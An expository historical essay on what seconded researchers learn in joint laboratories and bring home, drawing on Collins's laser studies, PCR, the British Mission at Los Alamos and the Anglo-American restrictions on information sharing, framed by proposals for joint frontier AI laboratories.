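# What seconded researchers learn in joint laboratories and take home to national programmes

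## What a researcher can carry home that a document cannot

A joint laboratory is a research organisation that several states or rival companies fund and staff together. Its members usually agree in advance which results they will share. Many of its researchers are secondees, lent by their employer or state for a fixed time. States and companies have pooled research in fields such as nuclear physics and microchips, and there are now proposals to do the same for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Secondees learn skills in a joint laboratory that none of its shared reports contain, and they take those skills with them when they leave.

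Suppose a state lends fifty researchers to a joint laboratory for three years, and every member of the laboratory receives the same papers, data and code. When the researchers return to their home programme, the national or company effort that sent them, they may bring knowledge that the programme could not have gained by reading. Any capability the programme gains beyond the agreed shared results is a spillover. To estimate how large spillovers have been, it helps to know what knowledge travels only with people and how easily it travels.

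### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, is usually credited with the idea that some knowledge is hard to write down, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". The historian Michael Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared state planning of science, and argued that a researcher's skill was too personal for any state to possess. A state that sends researchers abroad and calls them home is trying to get round this difficulty by employing the people who have the skill.

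The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons laboratories in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Carrigan (2007) quotes their definitions in full in *Learning to build the bomb*. Explicit knowledge is in words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into such a form, so it passes mainly through practice and personal contact. The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" is large, because a returning researcher can put some of what nobody had written down into a memo in the first week home.

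The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, split the idea into three kinds along roughly this line.

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not described, perhaps to keep a secret, perhaps because it never occurred to them that anyone needed telling. An engineer who does not mention that a certain cable must be short is an example.
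- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Riding the same bicycle through traffic takes this kind, because the unspoken customs of drivers differ from one place to another.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that relational knowledge is not tacit, because the person who has it could state it and others are simply ignorant of it. The objection may be right philosophically, but it makes little difference to a home programme. As Collins points out in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, until somebody states such knowledge, the only way to get it is to spend time with the person who has it, just as with the other kinds. Stephen Turner rejects the collective kind in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit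 Knowledge*, arguing that interactions between individuals can explain everything Collins attributes to knowledge held by a group, but on either view one person alone would not be enough.

Applying Collins's scheme to secondees requires inference, because he was not writing about them. A single returnee can bring home almost all the relational knowledge and write much of it down. One person can also bring home somatic skill, but colleagues acquire it only by working beside that person, as in an apprenticeship, which can be slow. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, more than three times the length of the secondment imagined above.

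Collective knowledge, such as a laboratory's shared sense of when a result is good enough, depends on a team and is hard for one researcher to practise among colleagues who work differently. Large projects also need a team because nobody on them knows more than a small part of the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi retold the story in The Independent, adding that the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

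### Laboratories that copied a laser

Some of the best evidence on what papers leave out concerns the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half that. The parts cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

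Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building TEA lasers spread. In the summer of 1971 he found five university departments and two government establishments in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), so it was clear which laboratories had succeeded.

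Nobody the sociologist Harry Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, even with preprints and internal reports. Scientists withheld some information deliberately, and one at a Canadian laboratory told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But much of what was missing had not seemed worth writing down. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so it needed a long lead to reach the top electrode, and the inductance of that lead stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

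In another case, a group did not know that a laser could work without precisely shaped electrodes. The source laboratory had supplied equations for the shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which the group found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

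Collins mapped twelve transfers of laser-building know-how between laboratories. Four involved somebody moving for a long period, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary worker. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. A long secondment is therefore not always necessary, although a device that fits on a bench is an easy case. It also matters who the contact is with. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A secondee who spends three years in meetings may likewise bring home little practical knowledge.

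Seven laboratories make a small sample, and Collins thought the field unusually well suited to his argument because it was new and experimental. He has since said that much of what these builders lacked was relational knowledge, which does eventually get written down. By 1974 an instruments journal had printed scale drawings of one design, with part numbers. An American group that set out to follow the drawings first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct.

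A later case involved a skill that was harder to pass on. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations die away very slowly in sapphire crystals, and no Western laboratory could match the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow researcher then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not match it. They succeeded in June 1999, when the Moscow researcher returned for another week of long days at the apparatus.

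The Glasgow group had mostly learned patience from the Russian, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a poor reading. They had also come to trust him, which kept them trying through months of bad results. By September a member of the Glasgow group had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which is close to what a home programme hopes for from a secondee. Collins saw no sign that the deepest sort of tacit knowledge had passed between the two groups, because they already shared a broad language of science. One or two people may therefore be able to carry most of the missing knowledge between laboratories of similar standing. A programme starting from much further back would have more to learn and would probably need to learn it from more people.

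### When the skill goes into a machine

Tacit knowledge also loses value over time because people build it into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Dennis writes that at first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work.

*The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) describes how hard the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, was even for its inventors. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, had the idea in April 1983. His first experiments failed, and he did not see convincing copies until that December. Reliable results took until November 1984, by which time Cetus had put a group of seven on the problem. Each round of copying also required heating the sample to 95 degrees Celsius, which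 ruined the enzyme that did the copying, so somebody had to add more every time. The group solved this by using an enzyme that survived the heat, taken from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. A machine could then do the heating and cooling unattended. Such machines went on sale in November 1987, along with a kit of ready-made ingredients, and within two years the joint venture that sold them had raised its annual sales from $4 million to more than $26 million.

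A researcher who brought PCR home in 1985 would have had a rare skill. Five years later, the home programme could have bought a machine that replaced most of that skill, provided that somebody was willing to sell it one. The machine did not replace the skill completely. In *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, technicians and forensic workers and found that PCR had standard uses in many places but remained "often problematic" in others. Still, the head start that a returnee provides is temporary, and for PCR it ended about four years after the first success.

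### What happens when the secondee returns

In a secondment, unlike emigration, study abroad or a change of job, both sides know from the start that the person will leave. This probably lets the home programme keep a post open and plan how to use what the returnee has learned, but it also gives the host good reason to consider what it lets a temporary colleague see. Few people in the historical record were strictly secondees, so evidence about students, visiting fellows or emigrants who later returned needs some adjustment before it applies to secondees.

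How much a home programme gains from a returnee depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and money it needs to use what that person knows. In Collins's study of lasers, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley, is another example. Physicists elsewhere often could not build one from Berkeley's many papers, so when Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. One person was enough there, but Tuve was already among the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s and had an institution behind him. The same graduate would have been much less useful in a place with no workshop. Skills can also disappear if people do not practise or teach them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned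 it, people would have to partly reinvent it to start again.

How much a host shares depends partly on relative gains, meaning what one member gains from cooperation compared with its rivals. A member can benefit and still object if it thinks a rival has benefited more. The British laser laboratories behaved similarly on a small scale. None of them refused a visit outright, but some showed visitors only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which is an effective way to withhold knowledge from a visitor who does not know what to ask. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The most open of the seven was a defence laboratory, which was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. A secondee can therefore work alongside the right people for three years and still miss much of their relational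 knowledge if they prefer not to share it.

### Three ways to measure what came home

The simplest measure of what a researcher brings home is how much sooner the home programme reached a given capability. Time is a suitable measure because missing know-how rarely stops a determined programme for good. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without that know-how fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had documents from a spy there, but both still had to rebuild much of the American effort for themselves.

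The second thing to measure is that rebuilding, the work that the home programme had to repeat even with its returnees. The count will be too high if it includes failures that came from trying something new. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes this to having the documents without the experience, but also says that the newcomers had insisted on designs completely unlike the old ones, so some of the failure would have happened to experienced people too.

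The third measure covers results that the home programme could not otherwise have reached soon enough to matter. These are the hardest to establish, because one competent laboratory can usually work out eventually what another has done.

None of the three means much without an estimate of what would have happened had nobody gone. The TEA laser shows how much that estimate can matter. The Canadians had the simple version running early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one by that autumn, and both stayed classified for two years. If the British defence laboratory had lent them an engineer for that period, and he had come home able to build both, the secondment would not have deserved full credit for both. The British laboratory was no more than six months behind on the sophisticated version, so he would have saved it six months at most. The idea for the simple version had apparently not occurred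 to anyone there, so he might have brought it home up to two years before the public announcement.

The comparison for the fifty researchers has to include the 150 researcher-years of work they would have done at home. It also has to include other ways of getting the same capability, such as short visits, hiring a foreign specialist, waiting until the instrument is on sale or, in AI, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. States also tend to send good people, who would probably have achieved something wherever they were. We cannot observe how the same country would have done if it had kept its researchers at home. The nearest substitutes are rival programmes that had the same papers but no returnees, or the programme's own pace before the researchers came back, and both are rough. An estimate of time saved that uses neither comparison is best read as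 an upper limit.

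## British scientists at Los Alamos and the British bomb

Between December 1943 and April 1947, about twenty scientists sent by Britain worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. Los Alamos was part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, which Britain joined as a junior partner under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. British leaders accepted this junior role partly because they wanted technical information for their own bomb project after the war. Britain formally began that project in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952.

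The British Mission, as the group called itself, comes closer to a secondment than most cases in this history, because the British government lent the scientists for the length of the war and planned to use what they learned. But the scientists already had relevant knowledge when they arrived. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had written the memorandum of March 1940 that persuaded British officials a bomb was feasible. The group would therefore have known some of what it knew in 1945 even if it had never gone to Los Alamos.

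Britain gave up little work at home by sending scientists to Los Alamos, so little has to be subtracted from any estimate of the benefit. It spent about half a million pounds on its own bomb research in 1943, when the Americans already expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars. A British study had concluded that an independent programme could not produce results in time to affect the war in Europe.

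### Who went and what they saw

Fakley's *The British Mission* names 19 members at Los Alamos, and Piccolo's *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (2023) gives the same number. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's study of tacit knowledge, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), puts the figure at over twenty. The counts probably differ because Fakley lists the visiting physicists Niels Bohr and Geoffrey Taylor separately as consultants and omits James Chadwick, the head of the mission, who spent most of his time in Washington. On either count, the British made up less than one per cent of a technical staff that reached about 3,000.

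General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, at first wanted the British to work as a separate group, with Chadwick assigning their tasks. The laboratory soon dropped that idea and placed them in its existing groups, which gave them a much better chance to learn. Most early arrivals were nuclear physicists, while many later ones worked on explosives and bomb assembly. According to Fakley, six of the 19 came to head joint groups of British and American staff, and a seventh headed a section. These seven had to judge other people's results as well as produce their own.

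The British visitors also passed know-how to their hosts. Los Alamos had plenty of theorists but few people with a feel for how explosions behave, and its early work on explosions was too mathematical. An official history quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi attributes "most of the simple intuitive considerations which give true physical understanding" to conversations with Taylor. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, called the British mission's help to the division essential. Groves also praised the mission's help, but thought the United States could have managed without it.

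The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. This left a serious gap in British knowledge, because plutonium was the explosive material in the bomb that Britain later set out to copy.

Other gaps arose because twenty people could not work on everything. Egon Bretscher and Anthony French worked on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and French recalled having nothing to do with the fission bomb (the ordinary atomic bomb) after he reached Los Alamos. A larger British group, of about 35, worked at Berkeley on a method of separating uranium, with full access to the project, and most stayed until the end of the war. Because Britain's first bomb used plutonium, much of what the Berkeley group learned was presumably of little immediate use in building it.

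### A manual written from memory

Members of the mission left their written records at Los Alamos, as the two governments had agreed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended the exchange of weapons information, and Piccolo reports that the British scientists lost access even to reports they had written themselves. A small committee of British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build a bomb, and the last of the British scientists, Ernest Titterton, left Los Alamos on 12 April.

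According to the UK government history *What's the Context?* (2022), American officials thought Britain was the country most likely to build a bomb next, because it could draw on the scientists who were coming home. They did not think helping Britain was in American interests.

The returnees wrote down what they could remember. MacKenzie and Spinardi, relying here on Margaret Gowing's official history, describe "a working manual" that its compilers hoped would let Britain duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Britain planned to copy the plutonium bomb design that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and used on Nagasaki. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos on the effects of the explosion, took charge of the British weapons work.

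Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, was an especially useful contributor to the manual. He had worked on central parts of the design and had also been spying for the Soviet Union. Describing the bomb for Soviet intelligence had given him an outstanding memory of the laboratory's work, and unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away with him. Britain therefore got more from Fuchs than it would have from an equally able scientist who kept to the rules, so he is a poor guide to what an ordinary secondee brings home. Britain lost his help when the authorities exposed him as a spy in 1950, more than two years before the test.

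The former Los Alamos staff could list the components of the bomb clearly and explain the principle on which it worked. They also knew a few useful tricks for handling plutonium, but their grasp of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make the vessels needed to cast it. The Americans had excluded them from this area.

Exclusion explains only some of their difficulties. The British felt confident about the explosives, which several of them had worked on, but they still met many practical problems, including a manufacturing fault they never cured and had to work around. They knew what a finished part should be like, but most of them had not learned how to make one. Techniques for assembling some of the electrical circuits "had very often to be invented", and the women on the production line then had to practise and perfect them. Physicists could not have brought that skill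 home from Los Alamos, because the people who had it there were technicians and engineers.

Some of what Britain lacked was explicit knowledge. The detailed numerical results of many experiments had stayed in the files at Los Alamos, so the British had to repeat the experiments. Copies of the results would have saved this work, but a larger number of experienced returnees probably would not have, because nobody remembers long tables of measurements.

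### Why the copy took more than five years

The British programme took more than five years from the decision of January 1947 to the test on 3 October 1952, or more than six if counted from February 1946, when an industrial group began work on producing plutonium. The Americans took about three years to build the first bomb, counting from 1942, and the work at Los Alamos took 27 months.

The programme also needed far more people than its first planners had expected. In November 1944 they envisaged a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 "non-industrial" (non-manual) staff, more than 1,000 of whom worked on weapons alone. The two totals are not quite comparable, since the first covers a single establishment and the second the whole national programme, but the weapons staff alone was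 more than two and a half times the size of the planned establishment.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give two causes for these difficulties besides missing know-how. Other parts of the British state had different priorities and obstructed the release of skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend than the United States on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. *What's the Context?* describes the country's finances in 1947 as desperate and notes that the ministers responsible for spending were absent when the committee made its decision.

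Even if British scientists had come back from Los Alamos knowing everything about the bomb itself, they could have brought Britain's first test forward by less than two years, judging roughly from when its reactors started up. Britain made its plutonium in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, which started up in October 1950 and June 1951. A reactor has to run for some time before anyone can extract plutonium from its fuel, so Britain could not have tested a bomb made with its own plutonium in 1950, however good its designers were.

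The true figure may be much smaller. The weapons team spent its last year in what Gowing called "a frantic race against time", and problems of design, assembly and plutonium supply were all unsolved until late. The bomb and the material for it seem to have been ready at about the same time, so it is hard to say that either delayed the other.

The delay over material was partly a delay over know-how, because building reactors and a plutonium plant takes know-how as well. Some British scientists had learned about reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal, but the mission at Los Alamos had seen little of how the Americans prepared plutonium. The shortage of staff is also hard to separate from know-how, because a returnee who knows what to do cannot use his knowledge if another department will not release the engineers he needs. More returnees would not have fixed this failure of absorptive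 capacity.

The British also created some of the extra work themselves. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off carrying a fully assembled bomb, as the Americans had done, and wanted the crew to complete the assembly in flight. Penney reluctantly changed the design in September 1950 because of worries about an accident during that step, and the team changed it again in 1951. Each change moved them further from what they had called "an object known to be successful", and after the first, a team had to go back to months of hand calculation. Complete records from Los Alamos would not have prevented this, because the Americans had not built the bomb that the British now wanted.

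### The Soviet programme and Livermore

The Soviet programme seems a natural comparison because it also drew on Fuchs's knowledge. Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had his documents. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet effort. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already developing his own design, but he and his colleagues judged it safer to copy one that worked. They tested their copy in 1949, about four years after Fuchs handed over the description.

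Khariton later maintained that the documents had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had an obvious reason to defend their achievement against the claim that a spy had done it for them, but his laboratory's history partly supports him. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the programme brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of the engineering.

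The documents and the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in 1945, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Any government could read the report and see from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. British scientists returning from Los Alamos brought home the same reassurance, but Britain would have had it without them.

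Counting from Hiroshima in August 1945, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb without returnees, and Britain took seven with them. Washington had been wrong about which country would be next. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority and mobilised a whole country to build an atomic industry, while Penney had trouble getting engineers released, so the gap is not evidence that returnees slowed Britain down. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, stress how large an effort plutonium production took in a country that the war had devastated. The comparison shows that a large state could succeed without returnees, but not how much longer Britain would have taken without its own.

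Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, removes one of these difficulties because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. It had Los Alamos's records but few people who had designed a weapon. Its core was a group of about forty from Berkeley, roughly half of them recent physics PhDs. Its founder, Edward Teller, had worked mainly on the hydrogen bomb at wartime Los Alamos. No security rule stopped Livermore's staff from consulting their colleagues at Los Alamos, but relations between the laboratories were bad, which made it harder to work together in person.

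Livermore had two failures in the spring of 1953, with deliberately unfamiliar designs. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. It did not have a successful test until March 1955, thirty months after it opened in September 1952. Los Alamos had needed slightly less time to produce the first bomb of all. The comparison is inexact, because Livermore was attempting something more advanced, with a different staff and in peacetime. Still, a good physics group with the documents and the material did not quickly become a reliable design laboratory.

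The main differences between the programmes, mostly from MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, are these:

| Programme | Experience of Los Alamos | Written knowledge from Los Alamos | Fissile material | Start to first success | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | None existed | None existed | Had to produce it | 1942 to 1945 | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union | Nobody | Fuchs's documents | Had to produce it | 1945 to 1949 | Succeeded |
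| Britain | About twenty people had worked there | A manual from memory and some papers from Fuchs | Had to produce it | 1947 to 1952 | Succeeded |
| Livermore | A small minority of staff | Full access for cleared staff | Came from national stock | 1952 to 1955 | Failed |

No two rows differ in only one respect. Britain had more experienced people than the Soviet Union but less money for the work, less political urgency and poorer documents. Livermore had better documents than either and did not have to make its own material, but it chose unfamiliar designs.

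### Did the know-how have to travel with people?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, and that countries trying to copy a bomb therefore end up partly reinventing it. Their evidence includes the British and Soviet histories and the growth of Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. A laboratory of roughly that size might have been sufficient if the work had required only textbook physics.

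They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers stressed the importance of judgement, which they learned by working beside senior colleagues. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

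This testimony needs some caution because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and it suited their case to say that only testing could train good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem but reply that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs could replace it. That is a fair reply, but the people they interviewed had mostly worked on highly refined weapons. A new nuclear power's first bomb is cruder and may require less judgement.

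The first tests of the other nuclear powers all seem to have succeeded, which is the most awkward fact for their argument. If a design team needed skills that only an experienced team could teach, some of these tests should have failed. They accept that this counts against a strong version of their view. They had heard rumours that an Indian test failed before the successful one of 1974, but an informed source told them that the rumours were false.

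A reasonable explanation is that a country with little plutonium and much prestige at stake will usually wait until it is confident before testing. Livermore had a national stockpile behind it and could risk failure with odd designs. On this reading, the newcomers' lack of know-how caused problems earlier, in workshops and on firing ranges, and they had solved most of them by the day of the test. The British scramble of 1952 fits this explanation well.

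This explanation makes the argument hard to test. If a failed first test shows that know-how was missing, and a successful one shows only that the team spent years acquiring it, the evidence has to come from how long the team took. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this cannot settle the matter either. Every programme in their study except Livermore had to produce fissile material while it designed the bomb, and they see no way of knowing how long the design alone would have taken. The programmes also differed in urgency and resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to estimate how many months or years the task would take.

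They also concede that the knowledge physicists lacked might have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, which a programme could get by hiring the right specialists at home. They think the historical record points the other way but call this conclusion tentative. Britain lacked both explicit and tacit knowledge. Measurements had to be repeated because records were lost, while production workers needed practice to make the circuits. Nobody has worked out how much of the five years was due to each.

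France offers another rough comparison, because it began without anyone who had designed a weapon at Los Alamos. The French scientists who took part in the Manhattan Project had worked only on producing fissile material. France set up its weapons research centres in 1955 and tested a bomb in February 1960, taking about as long as Britain. In 1957 it had more than 750 people working on the bomb, not counting those producing plutonium, and two years later it had three times as many. Britain had a weapons staff of just over 1,000 at the start of the final year before its test. These figures are only weak evidence that the returnees saved Britain staff rather than time, because the two countries may have counted their staff differently. France also started later, when the British test had shown that a country of its size could build a bomb.

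The benefit of having been at Los Alamos probably shrank over time. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb took that step faster than the Americans had, and MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for it. Fakley reports that when Britain and the United States resumed their exchange in 1958, they found that their separate work over the previous eleven years had been "remarkably similar". Fakley was a senior British defence ministry official and Penney had edited his text, so neither man was a detached judge of British success. But if Fakley is right, Britain had done much of the same work without new secondees or new American documents.

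Fakley also believes that the British programme would have taken a very different course without the wartime collaboration. That is easy to accept for the late 1940s, because the returnees gave Britain a leader who had seen the work done, a clear description of the bomb and a good idea of which problems were worth attacking. They may well have saved Britain a year or more of false starts, but no comparison can confirm that figure. The Soviet and French tests also make it unlikely that Britain would have failed without them.

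## How the United States limited what British and French scientists could learn

Some of the gaps in what British scientists took home from Los Alamos were deliberate. American officials decided which laboratories and plants foreign staff could enter, and the United States and Britain exchanged very little information in the first half of 1943.

Britain had been reluctant to collaborate at first, when it was ahead. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the project, describes how President Roosevelt suggested in October 1941 that the two countries coordinate their bomb research or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned that British knowledge was quickly losing its value. Anderson proposed closer cooperation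 that August, but by then, as Fakley notes, the US Army had taken over the American project and probably saw little that Britain could still contribute.

### Restricted interchange

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, on 14 December 1942 to argue for withholding information. According to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012), Conant thought the only good reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain had no plans to produce material for a bomb during the war, so it had no wartime use for knowledge about production.

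The committee overseeing the project, chaired by Bush, adopted this reasoning a day later in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), now in the National Security Archive. It considered ending all exchange, or sharing everything and letting staff move freely between the two programmes. It recommended a middle course, "restricted interchange", under which each country would receive only information it could use during the war. The British would receive research on plutonium, but no designs for the plants to produce it and nothing about bomb design.

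The committee admitted that the line between research and development was "nebulous", and that the same people often did both. This is a particular problem with visiting staff, because a censor can remove plant drawings from a file of research papers but cannot remove what a scientist who has worked on both knows about the plant.

The committee also estimated how refusal would affect the American programme. British results on one method of separating uranium would be helpful, though not vital. Hans Halban, a physicist working for the British in Canada, was "perhaps the man who has given the most thought" to reactors that use heavy water, but losing his group would not hamper the Americans "fatally". Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water or uranium ore. Losing the heavy water would slow the programme without crippling it, but the effect of losing the ore was harder to judge. The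 Americans were therefore willing to give up some useful help to keep their knowledge to themselves, and they did not expect to lose much.

Bush warned Roosevelt, in a covering letter also in the National Security Archive (1942), that the British would "undoubtedly object". Roosevelt approved the policy, and Churchill complained in a telegram of 16 February, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the American War Department wanted reports of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The Office of the Historian's *List of papers*, a guide to the American diplomatic record, shows that he sent two more messages on 27 February and another on 20 March, and that Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser, was still promising an answer in mid-April.

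Meanwhile, British officials stopped sending scientists to confer with the Americans. Bush wrote to Hopkins on 31 March that the recent failure of scientific exchange was "entirely due to British refusal to collaborate" (quoted in Turchetti, 2020, *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*). The halt was probably a bargaining move, since Britain was asking for more contact at the time. It was a weak move because Britain had fallen behind and stood to lose more from the halt than the Americans did.

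Conant's letter did not mention commerce, but Wellerstein says that Conant and Bush both suspected Britain of wanting the knowledge for its scientific and commercial standing after the war. Britain's choice of negotiator deepened the suspicion, because Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, came from the chemical company ICI. According to Turchetti, American companies such as DuPont hoped to profit from atomic energy themselves and welcomed the later decision to replace Akers.

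Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, gave Bush and Hopkins a franker explanation when they met on 25 May 1943. By Bush's account, Cherwell said Britain wanted the manufacturing information so that it could make the weapon itself after the war. The Americans had been right to expect Britain to use what it learned after the war, but much of their suspicion had been about industrial uses rather than the military one Cherwell described.

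### What the Quebec Agreement allowed

Roosevelt agreed during Churchill's visit that May to resume the exchange, but the officials still had to settle the terms. Bush and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, met Churchill in London in July, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. (An archived page from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *British Mission*, puts the agreement in August 1942, before the dispute that it settled.)

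Under the *Quebec Agreement*, the United States and Britain promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. Because the United States was bearing most of the burden of production, the president would set the terms on which Britain could share in "post-war advantages of an industrial or commercial character". Churchill disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the president thought fair. According to Lee, he also accepted American command of the Normandy landings in return for renewed collaboration.

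The rules on exchange kept much of the distinction Conant had wanted. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Groves, quotes them in a comment on Wellerstein's article. People working on the same part of the research were to have "full and effective interchange", but the design, construction and operation of large plants came under "ad hoc arrangements". Groves could decide those arrangements, and Norris thinks he used them to withhold what he wanted.

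Comparing the policy of December 1942 with what followed shows where the agreement made a difference to staff:

| Area of work | Policy proposed in December 1942 | After the Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | No exchange, because Britain was not working on it | About 35 British staff worked at Berkeley |
| Separation of uranium by diffusion | Free exchange between those designing the plants | British staff joined the work but left by autumn 1944 |
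| Plutonium production | Research only, with no plant designs | The British saw almost nothing of the production site at Hanford |
| Bomb design | No exchange | About twenty British staff worked at Los Alamos, outside the groups preparing plutonium |

The Americans relaxed the restrictions most in bomb design and electromagnetic separation, where they could make immediate use of skilled people. They kept almost all the restrictions in place at Hanford, where the British had less to offer and much to learn. Of the British, only Chadwick, the head of their mission, visited Hanford, and he went once.

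Groves also considered where visiting scientists might go after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, had not become a British citizen, and Groves admitted him to Los Alamos only after Chadwick intervened and Groves interviewed him in person.

### The French scientists in Montreal

Groves had more reason to worry about Montreal, where Britain and Canada set up a joint laboratory at the end of 1942. It employed five scientists who had made their careers in France: Halban, Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Jules Guéron and Pierre Auger. They were exiles whom the British had hired, not secondees in the strict sense, since no French government had lent them. But they hoped to work in France again after the war, so for Groves they posed much the same problem.

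Halban and Kowarski had belonged to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which announced in 1939 that nuclear chain reactions were possible. They escaped to England in 1940 with the French supply of heavy water, and this gave Britain its lead in that line of research.

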